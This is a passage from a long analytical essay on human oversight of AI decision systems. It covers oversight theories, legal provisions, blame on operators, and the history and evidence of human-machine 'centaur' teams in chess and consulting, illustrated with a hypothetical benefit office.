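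Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Her oversight is ineffective however hard she tries. The same may be true of a caseworker on her seven-hundredth routine claim, and if so, the fault lies in the design of the job.

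An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A bonus for each cleared file works against this. Less obviously, a rule that she must write a report when she overrides the model, but not when she agrees with it, does too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let an output stand if they expect trouble explaining an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on research into job design, acknowledges that designers can't rule out bad intentions but suggests that motivating work makes good ones more likely.

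Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so in their theory an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The conditions come in degrees, and the theory sets no general threshold for "enough". This makes it more useful for finding what an office lacks than for certifying that it lacks nothing.

It also exposes a gap in the AI Act. Duties (a) to (e) mostly concern power, knowledge and attention, and Sterz and colleagues find little in the text that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. A provider could supply everything these duties require, and the office using the system could still pay its caseworkers for each decision they sign, which would give them a reason to sign without checking.

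Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An office can check Sterz and colleagues' conditions before it starts, but to apply this measure it has to count wrong refusals afterwards. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is detecting errors and deciding whether to override them, and the most demanding is synergy.

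They also break monitoring and intervention into steps, any of which can fail. With the misread payslip, the caseworker must have access to the relevant document, notice that its figure differs from the model's, and realise that the difference affects the claim. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to change the outcome, and the change must be feasible. If correcting one claim takes forty minutes and a supervisor expects twelve claims an hour, the change is hardly feasible, even if the software allows it.

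One caseworker can't catch everything even when all these steps succeed, because some faults appear only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the task layer, where people and the AI do the work, from an oversight layer, which they divide into at least three parts:

- In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs before they do harm. The caseworker stops the wrong refusal.
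- In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it. An analyst sees that refusals have doubled among people with weekly payslips and has the payslip reader retrained.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. An official establishes that the office never tested the reader on weekly payslips and orders it to do so.

Gaube and colleagues turned this framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. They didn't test whether organisations that fill in the template cause less harm.

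### Running a process and checking it

Dividing oversight into layers raises the question of whether someone who helps produce decisions can also oversee them. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that oversight is a corrective role, a demanding form of being on the loop. When acting as an overseer, a person is not a necessary link in the chain that produces decisions.

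Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, so a caseworker who must sign every letter can also oversee the model. She is part of the process when she supplies the required signature, and she corrects it from outside when she notices that something is wrong and stops a letter. The separation between the roles is conceptual, and she may perform both in the same few minutes with the same file.

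Baum and Laux's claim fits most of Article 14, but not all. Duty (b), on automation bias, applies particularly to systems that provide recommendations for decisions people will take, so the drafters clearly expected some overseers to be decision-makers too. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes those people necessary to the decision. These provisions don't refute Baum and Laux, who say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms. But the provisions suggest a weaker claim that is easier to defend: being necessary to a decision isn't enough for oversight, but is compatible with it.

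The practical problem remains even if only the weaker claim holds. Someone who runs a process has reasons to want it to keep running, and when she checks it she is partly checking her own work. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must find the best job candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people the system ranked lower, her two duties conflict. A caseworker with a weekly target faces the same conflict each time she considers reopening a file.

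A second threat to independence develops slowly. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. After she has worked with it for years, her sense of what a patient in danger looks like comes partly from the system's predictions. She can still override it, but she is less likely to notice the kind of patient it was built to overlook. She has no conflict of interest and may be excellent at her job, so training and good intentions would not obviously help.

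Baum and Laux offer two remedies. The first is to put an independent person at another layer when the frontline worker has to hold both roles. In the benefit office, a reviewer from a different team could decide 50 random claims a week without seeing the model's proposal or the caseworker's decision, and then compare the two sets of decisions. If the reviewer is about as accurate as the caseworker, at 85%, both will make mistakes, so a difference is a reason to look again but doesn't prove an error. The second remedy is to build disagreement into the work, for example by showing the caseworker where her decision differs from an independent benchmark. They don't claim that either remedy removes the tension. The first probably protects better against the clinician's problem, as long as the reviewer hasn't also spent years working with the same system.

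### Green: oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green doubts that such improvements would fix the policies now in force. He collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, citing experiments and field studies in which people often followed bad advice and overrode good advice. If they can't, he argues, an oversight requirement allows a government to adopt an algorithm that it couldn't otherwise have defended.

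His main example of the second step is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It held that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if scores may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use them. If they are meant to improve sentencing, they must change some sentences, which is what worried the court. By relying on judges' discretion, the court approved the program without resolving this conflict.

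The dilemma is slightly too simple, because a score could work as a second opinion that prompts the judge to reread the file, so that any change in the sentence comes from her own reasoning. Whether judges use scores this way, and sentence better as a result, is an empirical question, and Green objects that courts and legislators assume the answer.

He is also sceptical of guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He argues that if a government distrusts an algorithm enough to want frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The benefit office example shows another weakness of such guidance. A perfect reviewer would override the office's model on 100 of 1,000 claims, but on only 10 if the model were right 99% of the time. A low override rate can therefore mean a careless reviewer or a good model. To tell which,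 an inspector would have to know how many overrides were correct and how many were wrong.

Green's advice to fix the algorithm or drop it suits systems that should never have been in use best. It is less suited to a model that gets 900 of 1,000 weekly claims right when a caseworker alone gets 850. Dropping that model would mean 50 fewer correct decisions a week, and no one can say in advance which 100 claims it will get wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in the AI Act as intended for such residual risks, which technical safeguards can't eliminate.

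Green proposes replacing the current policies with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't start without approval. The benefit office would therefore have to test its signature rule before launch. If it found 870 correct decisions with the signature and 900 without, it would have to explain what purpose the signature served.

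There might be a good reason to require human oversight despite Green's criticism, which is mainly about protection against errors. Green also describes reasons for human judgment that don't depend on accuracy. Officials such as judges and social workers need discretion because general rules don't fit every case. People subject to automated decisions often get no notice of them and no real chance to inspect or challenge them.

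Contestability is the easiest of these reasons to defend. A claimant whose household fits none of the form's categories needs someone who can consider facts the model never received and change the result. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention after many solely automated decisions. Green objects that this right puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it, and that a remedy may come slowly. He is right about the burden, but that is at least as good a reason to improve appeals, or to have a person judge the case before any refusal takes effect, as it is to abandon the right. Review before a refusal is much better for someone who would miss a rent payment while an appeal is pending, but neither review nor appeal helps her if the person responsible signs off without reading the case.

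The office also owes the claimant reasons. A model can print the rule it applied and the income it read from the payslip, which may be a full explanation when the claim depends only on arithmetic. But if the refusal depends on whether the claimant and her lodger live as a couple, someone has to decide which facts count and be ready to defend that choice when she disputes it. A caseworker who has weighed the evidence can do this, but one who signed the decision without reading it can only repeat the model's explanation as if it were her own, which is arguably worse than telling the claimant that nobody reviewed her case.

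### Elish: blame for the nearest operator

Oversight rules may also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, rather than a driver, by putting the blame on a person who had limited control over what happened.

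One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information, in a plant whose managers had ignored repeated trouble with a filter in the water system. The press blamed human error. The president's commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also described systemic problems.

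Elish finds a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking down. Green describes a government case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

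Elish notes that not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and months of investigation had traced it to the software before the press reported it. She infers that operators are most exposed to blame right after a sudden, public accident in which they had some control but not enough. Her evidence is a handful of well-known cases, which can't show how often this happens, and she studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives a legal reason for blame to fall on the nearest operator, who is often the easiest person to sue. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends Elish's point to a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug, where the blame falls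 on the nurse who was the human in the loop and didn't catch the error.

A compulsory signature seems almost designed to have this effect in the benefit office. When a newspaper reports that the office wrongly refused a family, the letter has the caseworker's name on it, not the name of the manager who hired two people to do the work of nine.

The best reply is that removing the caseworker wouldn't make anyone else answer for the decision. The supplier could blame the office's data, the office could blame the supplier's model, and both could blame the rules. Accountability, which Sterz and colleagues take to mean an obligation to explain and justify one's actions, needs a person who can be asked to do so. Being accountable may also make the caseworker more attentive, although it can add stress and, like having to report overrides, push her towards agreeing with the model.

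Sterz and colleagues' conditions show when it is fair to hold her to that obligation. The caseworker shares responsibility for the refusal if she had the payslip, the time to read it and the power to stop the letter. If she had under five minutes and no payslip, she lacked epistemic access, so on their account she isn't morally responsible for missing the error, even if she signed off. Their account also allows several people to be responsible for the same harm. An office that wants a person to answer for each decision could therefore record what each party controlled: the caseworker assessed the evidence in front of her, the manager set the minutes per file, and the supplier provided the payslip reader.

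## Centaur: from assisted chess to divided work

Even an exact record of what the caseworker, the manager and the supplier each controlled doesn't show whether the caseworker improved the decisions. People who call an arrangement a centaur are usually claiming that she did, because the word implies that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. That implication comes from chess, where every game ends in a score.

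### Advanced Chess at León

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that computers tended to be good at what people were bad at, and vice versa, so he wondered what would happen if the two played as partners. In June 1998 he tried this against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and called it Advanced Chess. Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice and made the final decision on his own moves.

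The program worked out the consequences of the moves a player was considering and exposed tactical blunders. With a database of a few million games, the players had to remember much less about openings. This left them free to plan, but Kasparov thought the games were far from perfect because the players had little time on the clock to consult the machines.

A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they drew 3–3. The Independent reported two wins each and two draws, followed by a five-minute play-off that Kasparov won. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but ten games is a very small sample. At most, the match shows that a program can narrow the gap between two people. It couldn't have shown that a centaur beats a computer, because both players were centaurs.

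The next year Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. The Independent described Anand as completely at home with computers, unlike Karpov, and guessed that the difference was partly generational. Using the computer well may therefore be a separate skill, though Anand may simply have been the stronger player by then.

### Two amateurs and three computers

Freestyle chess removed the remaining restrictions. Players could form teams, use any number of computers, or phone a grandmaster during a game. In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the first tournament in the PAL/CSS Freestyle series, held on the German company ChessBase's server. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won it under the name ZackS.

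ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. A chess rating predicts results from the gap between two players. If $d$ is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

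$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Cramton was rated at least 915 points below Dobrov's colleague, so $E$ is about 0.005, or one draw in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because US and international ratings differ somewhat. Without computers, the amateurs would have had almost no chance in the final. Some spectators suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping them. Kasparov denied it and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it anyway.

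They used ordinary computers, a PC with an AMD 3200+ processor and two Pentium machines running at 2.8 and 1.6 GHz. In their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton thanks his father for the use of a computer. The players relied mainly on the chess programs (engines) Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

For each move, Cramton and Stephen usually picked three candidates or fewer, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. They then analysed different lines separately. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position, and looked for consequences beyond the point where an engine stopped calculating.

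The amateurs did much of their work before the games. Stephen had tested the opening they used in the third game of the final in hundreds of games on the server, and he had found a sharp continuation in an old correspondence game. By the time Dobrov had to think, ZackS had gained two minutes on the clock. Later in that game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The amateurs played a queen move instead, because it forced Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his pawns. They won that game and drew the other three.

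Kasparov concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for either comparison. A single decisive game settled the final. If two equally strong teams play four games and draw about half the time, one of them still comes out ahead 73% of the time. In an earlier match, ZackS had also nearly lost a game in which they ran short of time in a complicated position. Nobody measured the process. Kasparov inferred that it was better because its users had won, which makes it hard to say what would have counted against his claim. The amateurs' preparation could just as well be a kind of chess strength that their ratings didn't measure.

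The results for the most powerful computers are also ambiguous. Hydra, a chess machine owned by the tournament's sponsor, entered in two versions. Its team explained in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* that the 16-processor version played entirely by itself, while a person intervened in the play of the 32-processor version. Hydra's failure is therefore at least as much evidence against strong hardware in general as against machines playing without people. This fits Kasparov's view of process, but it doesn't show that adding a person is enough.

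### Engines that played by themselves

In the second PAL/CSS tournament, in early 2006, a player named Vigi Varkey let the engine Rybka choose every move and won the main round with 7.5 points out of 8, according to ChessBase's preview of the third tournament. Most of the 30 titled players failed to reach the final. But Zorchamp, Hydra's sponsor, won the final as a centaur, apparently without relying completely on his machine.

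In 2006 each side had 45 minutes for the game plus 5 seconds a move, down from 60 minutes and 15 seconds in 2005. The shorter limit hurt people's play more than engines'. One Czech team had to coordinate four players and six computers, and was in constant danger of running out of time. For the third tournament the organisers went back to 60 minutes and 15 seconds to relieve the time pressure on centaurs. Whether a person added anything therefore depended partly on the time limit the organisers set, much as it depends in a benefit office on how many minutes the manager allows per file. Rybka had also become the most successful engine in the field by 2006, so the time limit wasn't the only change from the year before.

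Something similar happened in 2007. A 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 participants in the main round of the sixth event (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but came sixth in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, won the final, playing with his wife, an International Master.

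Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in and organised Freestyle events, later offered an explanation for this pattern. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), he writes that centaurs did better in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone, than in large open ones, where players find out who they will face at short notice. Centaurs with time to prepare could choose openings that suited them and analyse the critical positions beforehand. If he is right, part of the person's contribution came before the game.

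### Regan's comparison of the moves

Tournament results depend on pairings and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He covered all eight PAL/CSS tournaments from 2005 to 2008, which supplied 850 performances of at least 100 moves each. Against these he set 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Half came from international computer tournaments and half from long matches between engines that a testing group, CEGT, had organised. He then ran every position through Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013 and stronger than anything the Freestyle teams had, and used three measures of quality:

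- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's own choice.
- Raw error is the average amount by which a move falls short of the best one by Stockfish's evaluation, in units of roughly a pawn.
- Scaled error adjusts each error for how lopsided the position is, because players make larger raw errors when they are already ahead or behind.

The Freestyle teams clearly led on move-matching, with 8 of the best 10 performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100, but they did slightly worse than the engines on raw and scaled error.

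Both results can be true, because a team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still lose slightly more per move on average. Suppose the team agrees with Stockfish on nine moves out of ten and loses half a pawn on the tenth, for an average error of 0.05. An engine that agrees on only six of the ten but loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other four has an average error of 0.04. It is a guess that this happened in the Freestyle games, but one would expect occasional large mistakes from people who enter moves by hand and run short of time.

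The engines did well on the error measures mostly because of the CEGT matches, where each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 45 to 90 minutes for the whole game, depending on the tournament, plus 5 to 30 seconds for each move. The engines' extra time may explain part of the difference, in which case the error measures are somewhat unfair to the teams.

Move-matching has its own weakness, because teams that consult an engine tend to agree with any engine that resembles it. In an earlier version of the study, Regan judged moves with Rybka 3, and many of the teams had chosen their moves with earlier versions of Rybka. He repeated the work with Stockfish to reduce this bias. The lead in move-matching remained, even when he added engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event. Regan concedes that the engine he used to judge moves rarely spent more than 20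 seconds on each, much less than the players had, but he thinks a quick check is still sensitive to the overall quality of play.

So the Freestyle teams probably chose their moves differently from engines alone, and their choices were probably closer to those of a later, stronger program. It is much less certain that they played better overall.

### How large the centaurs' lead was in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 comes closer to a direct test. Thirty invited players met in a round robin. In each round, a player could act as a centaur or let an engine play automatically from a prepared set of openings. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

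That is about 56%, a small lead, and some of it came from the draw for colours. White has an advantage in chess, and the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games, scoring 65% with White and 44% with Black. With the colours evenly divided they would have scored about 54%, only one and a half standard errors above an even result, so chance could easily have produced that lead.

The centaurs' lead also depended on which engine they faced. A private engine on unusually powerful hardware, with 16 or 20 cores, played 30 of the 96 games and broke even, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. The centaurs' whole advantage came from the other 66 games. Players could also choose when to leave the work to an engine, often because they had other obligations that day, so the two groups of games may have differed in more than whether a person took part.

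Nickel describes what the person did more specifically than Kasparov does. A centaur could decide how long to spend on a position, compare several engines, choose between moves that the engines rated equally, and aim at known weaknesses in the opposing engine. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, which suggested to Nickel that they gained mostly from better-prepared openings. But people also made operating errors, needed time to run the analysis, and sometimes interrupted a search that would have found the right move. An engine playing alone lost no time this way and could keep calculating while its opponent thought.

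A game from the ninth round shows how easily the person's part could go wrong. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted them and exchanged queens after three and a half minutes. During that time, his opponent noticed that Komodo, one of the opponent's own engines, was analysing the check, and saw how strong it was. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, while Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. Both players were centaurs with good machines, but nothing on Günes's screen gave him the reason he needed to doubt the particular engines he was using.

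### The person's share shrinks

In a large Freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. But the longest record of centaur play comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he won the 32nd world championship with a score of +2, meaning two more wins than losses. One of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship on +12, and Edwards won a North American event on +9 in 1996. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly finish without anyone winning a game.

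A few years earlier, Edwards could still win by research. In a 2017 tournament he beat the Russian correspondence champion with an opening move that people and machines had both overlooked because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece. He thought of the move and used a computer to confirm it. He dates the end of such wins to the arrival of engines built on neural networks, which left little for this kind of research to find. In the world final he tried to exploit what he thought was the main remaining human advantage, long manoeuvres behind a fixed wall of pawns. He spent dozens of moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn, and believed he could force it further. But that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. The game was drawn at move 119.

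Correspondence chess, like the match at León, sets one centaur against another, so draws show only that the players can't gain an advantage over each other. That could be because no player improves on the engine, or because all of them improve on it by about the same amount. Chess between players who make no serious mistakes also probably ends in a draw, and most jobs have no such limit. Edwards comes close to concluding that the person now adds nothing when he warns that accountants, doctors and lawyers will face the same pressure within a decade. His explanation that the engines now find nearly everything he used to find for himself supports that conclusion.

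Correspondence tournaments are also too slow to track changes in the engines closely. The final in *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) began in August 2022 and finished in June 2026, and the engines changed a good deal in that time. The final used Chess960, whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings much less useful. Its seven players still needed an additional tie-break, though that doesn't show how many games they drew.

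The economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* had drawn on Regan's data, described a further step on the blog Marginal Revolution, in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). In his view, the human partner had chosen which program to follow when the programs disagreed, and had seldom added chess judgment. Engines then became so strong that for years this choice no longer made sense. It became useful again when strong engines that worked on different principles appeared, but by then a program could make the choice. Cowen's example is work by Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at puzzles that are hard for ordinary chess programs, because it could switch to another system when one got stuck.

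Cowen gives too little credit to ZackS, who prepared their own openings and overruled the engines on a queen move. But he is right about much of what Nickel lists, and choosing between engines is where Günes failed. The section "What a person adds to a machine's accuracy" discusses how a machine's accuracy relates in general to how much a person can contribute.

### A model with human intuition built in

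By the time centaurs' advantage in chess was fading, people were already using the word in other fields. Robert O. Work, a US deputy defence secretary, argued for "centaur" weapons systems that would combine AI with human capabilities and require human control. That use is close to human-in-the-loop because the main requirement is that a person keeps control.

Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, quote Kasparov's sentence about process but use "centaur" quite differently, to mean a model with human intuition built into it. They compare ordinary human-in-the-loop systems to two businesses in a partnership, which may or may not listen to each other, and centaurs to a merger. Their centaur must learn from data about people's intuitive judgments. It must also learn through what they call symbiotic learning, in which person and algorithm give each other feedback and the person's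 input directly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

They exclude some systems that might seem to qualify. A model that learns only from people's written chains of reasoning is not fully a centaur, because they consider intuition to be unconscious pattern recognition, and written reasoning is conscious and orderly. Prompting a model probably doesn't make it a centaur either, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But they count much of the success of large language models as a success for centaurs, because developers adjust these models using people's ratings of the models' answers.

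Saghafian's group worked with the Mayo Clinic on predicting which transplant patients would have to return to hospital. The centaur, which added the experts' intuition to the algorithm, did best, although even the best expert did much worse than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs on average do worse than the better of their two members, so this would be an exception. One explanation is that the experts supplied information to the model but could not overrule it when it was right.

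Drawing on psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Saghafian and Idan hold that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is stable and people get reliable feedback on their past judgments. They also say that centaurs use intuition only as far as it is beneficial, because they limit how much it can change the weights. That doesn't follow, because a limit only caps the harm bad intuition can do. Someone still has to test whether the changes it allows are improvements. Caseworkers in the benefit office would probably not get reliable feedback. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim rarely learns of it unless the claimant appeals, so she may be confident in hunches that are inaccurate.

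Suppose the office trained its model on the caseworker's hunches anyway and then let it send every letter. The system would be a centaur by Saghafian and Idan's definition, even with no human in the loop. A claimant told that "a human-AI centaur" had decided her claim would almost certainly think a person had taken part in the decision.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

In office work, a "centaur" is someone who divides work with a chatbot, giving it some tasks and keeping others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced this usage in 2023, and used "cyborg" for someone who interleaves their own work with the AI's throughout. Their experiment involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On another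 task, which the researchers chose to be beyond the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4 has long been out of date, so these figures don't predict what a consultant would gain today.

A later study adds a category for people who hand nearly everything to the AI. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 244 consultants, using GPT-4, had to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and sorted the consultants by two questions: who chose what to do next, and who worked out how to do it.

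| | The person works out how | The AI largely works out how |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses what to do | Centaur, 14% | Cyborg, 60% |
| The AI chooses what to do | Nobody in the study | Self-automator, 27% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Cyborgs kept up a dialogue with the AI on every part of the problem, giving it roles to play, challenging its answers and pointing out contradictions. Centaurs used it for particular purposes, such as learning about an unfamiliar industry or polishing text they had written. Self-automators gave it the data and instructions and accepted the result with few or no changes.

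Centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some of the cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, as a careful user is supposed to, and its confident justification persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. More effort doesn't cure this form of automation bias, because the effort goes into questioning the same source that made the mistake.

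Candelon and colleagues also report different effects on skill. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business but learned little about using AI. Cyborgs kept their knowledge of the business and became better at working with AI. Self-automators gained neither kind of skill.

The consultants chose their own styles, which weakens these comparisons. Someone who already understood the problem had less need to hand it over and was also more likely to get it right, so the experiment can't show that a self-automator told to work like a centaur would become more accurate. There were also only about 34 centaurs, and the article ranks the three groups on accuracy without giving their rates. The experiment is more convincing as evidence of how differently people work under identical instructions. More than a quarter of these highly trained professionals handed over the thinking even though they knew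 someone would evaluate the result.

The benefit office could find all three styles among caseworkers who sign the same kind of letter. A centaur reads the file and uses the model only to look up a rule, a cyborg goes back and forth with it over every paragraph, and a self-automator signs what it writes. Candelon and colleagues warn that an office can't tell a cyborg from a self-automator by counting edits or accepted proposals, since both may end up accepting the text unchanged.

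The table's empty cell is for people who let the AI choose the tasks but do the work themselves. None of the consultants did this, but nobody required them to, and an employer could. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who has to serve a machine in this way a "reverse centaur". In the benefit office, this would be a caseworker who scans the documents and fills in the boxes shown on her screen, at a pace the software sets, while the model decides the claim. She is busy all day and may be necessary to every decision, but she does only the parts the machine can't. A supplier could truthfully describe that office as a division of labour between person and machine.

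### What the uses share

The chess team, Saghafian and Idan's model and the consultant who divides tasks have little in common beyond a minimum. In each, something from a person and something from a machine go into the same result, and the two contributions differ in kind. The person needn't be present when the result comes out, needn't have the last word, and needn't learn anything. (A language model that researchers named Centaur in 2025 is unrelated.)

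The word also implies that the pair does better than either member alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. A reverse centaur meets the minimum definition, but the term doesn't imply that advantage for the person in it. For the other kinds of centaur, the evidence of synergy is uneven. Freestyle teams probably had a small advantage over engines for a few years, and Saghafian and Idan report an advantage with Mayo Clinic patients. Neither consultant study establishes synergy, because neither scored what GPT-4 produced without a consultant.

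Whether this holds in the benefit office depends on where the errors are. Suppose 600 of the week's 1,000 claims depend on tax records and 400 on letters from doctors and similar sources. The office gives the tax-record claims to the model and the rest to the caseworker.

| Right decisions | Tax records (600) | Letters (400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 580 | 320 | 900 |
| Caseworker alone | 490 | 360 | 850 |
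| Split by type | 580 | 360 | 940 |

The split gets 40 more decisions right than the model alone, even though the caseworker is worse overall. But a caseworker with the same total could get 540 of the tax claims and 310 of the letters right. She would then be worse than the model at both, and the split would produce only 890 correct decisions. The office can't tell which caseworker it has until it scores each kind of claim separately.

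It would also have to repeat the count whenever the supplier updates the model. If a new version gets 370 of the letter claims right and does no worse on tax records, it would reach 950 correct decisions by itself. Splitting the work, which used to add 40 correct decisions a week, would then lose 10, even though the caseworker works as well as before.

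## Augmented intelligence: technology meant to improve the person

An office that splits claims between a model and a caseworker treats the caseworker's skill as fixed, so she has less to do as the model improves. People who speak of augmented intelligence want the technology to make her better at deciding. The idea is nearly as old as AI, and its early writers disagreed about what the technology would improve.

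### What Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart wanted to amplify

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) noted in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* that a workman can command a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. He wrote that a device that multiplied thinking by the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

To build an intelligence amplifier, Ashby had to define intelligence as something a machine could amplify, and he chose selection. A random process will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking the right one. Picking one option from $n$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, so Ashby could measure how much a person contributes and how much a machine adds.

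His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit of selection. The man's secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. The man's one-bit choice has therefore led to a much larger selection by somebody else. Ashby compared this to a stoker, who keeps a factory running with the small effort of shovelling coal.

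Ashby had already built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. He specified that its four needles should rest at the centre. Whenever they drifted, the machine tried new settings from a store of about 300,000 random combinations until they returned. Ashby did not know in advance which combination would work. He thought a larger machine could do the same for an economy, given targets such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and at least £500 a year for every family.

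Whoever set those targets might never understand why the resulting economy worked. Ashby wanted to amplify the effect of a person's choices, even if her understanding didn't improve. By his standard, a benefit office that set its criteria and let the model send every letter would have an excellent intelligence amplifier.

J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist, was more interested in the thinking itself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described trying to record what he did during his working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured noise in the same way. He spent several hours putting the results into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed,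 with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they involved.

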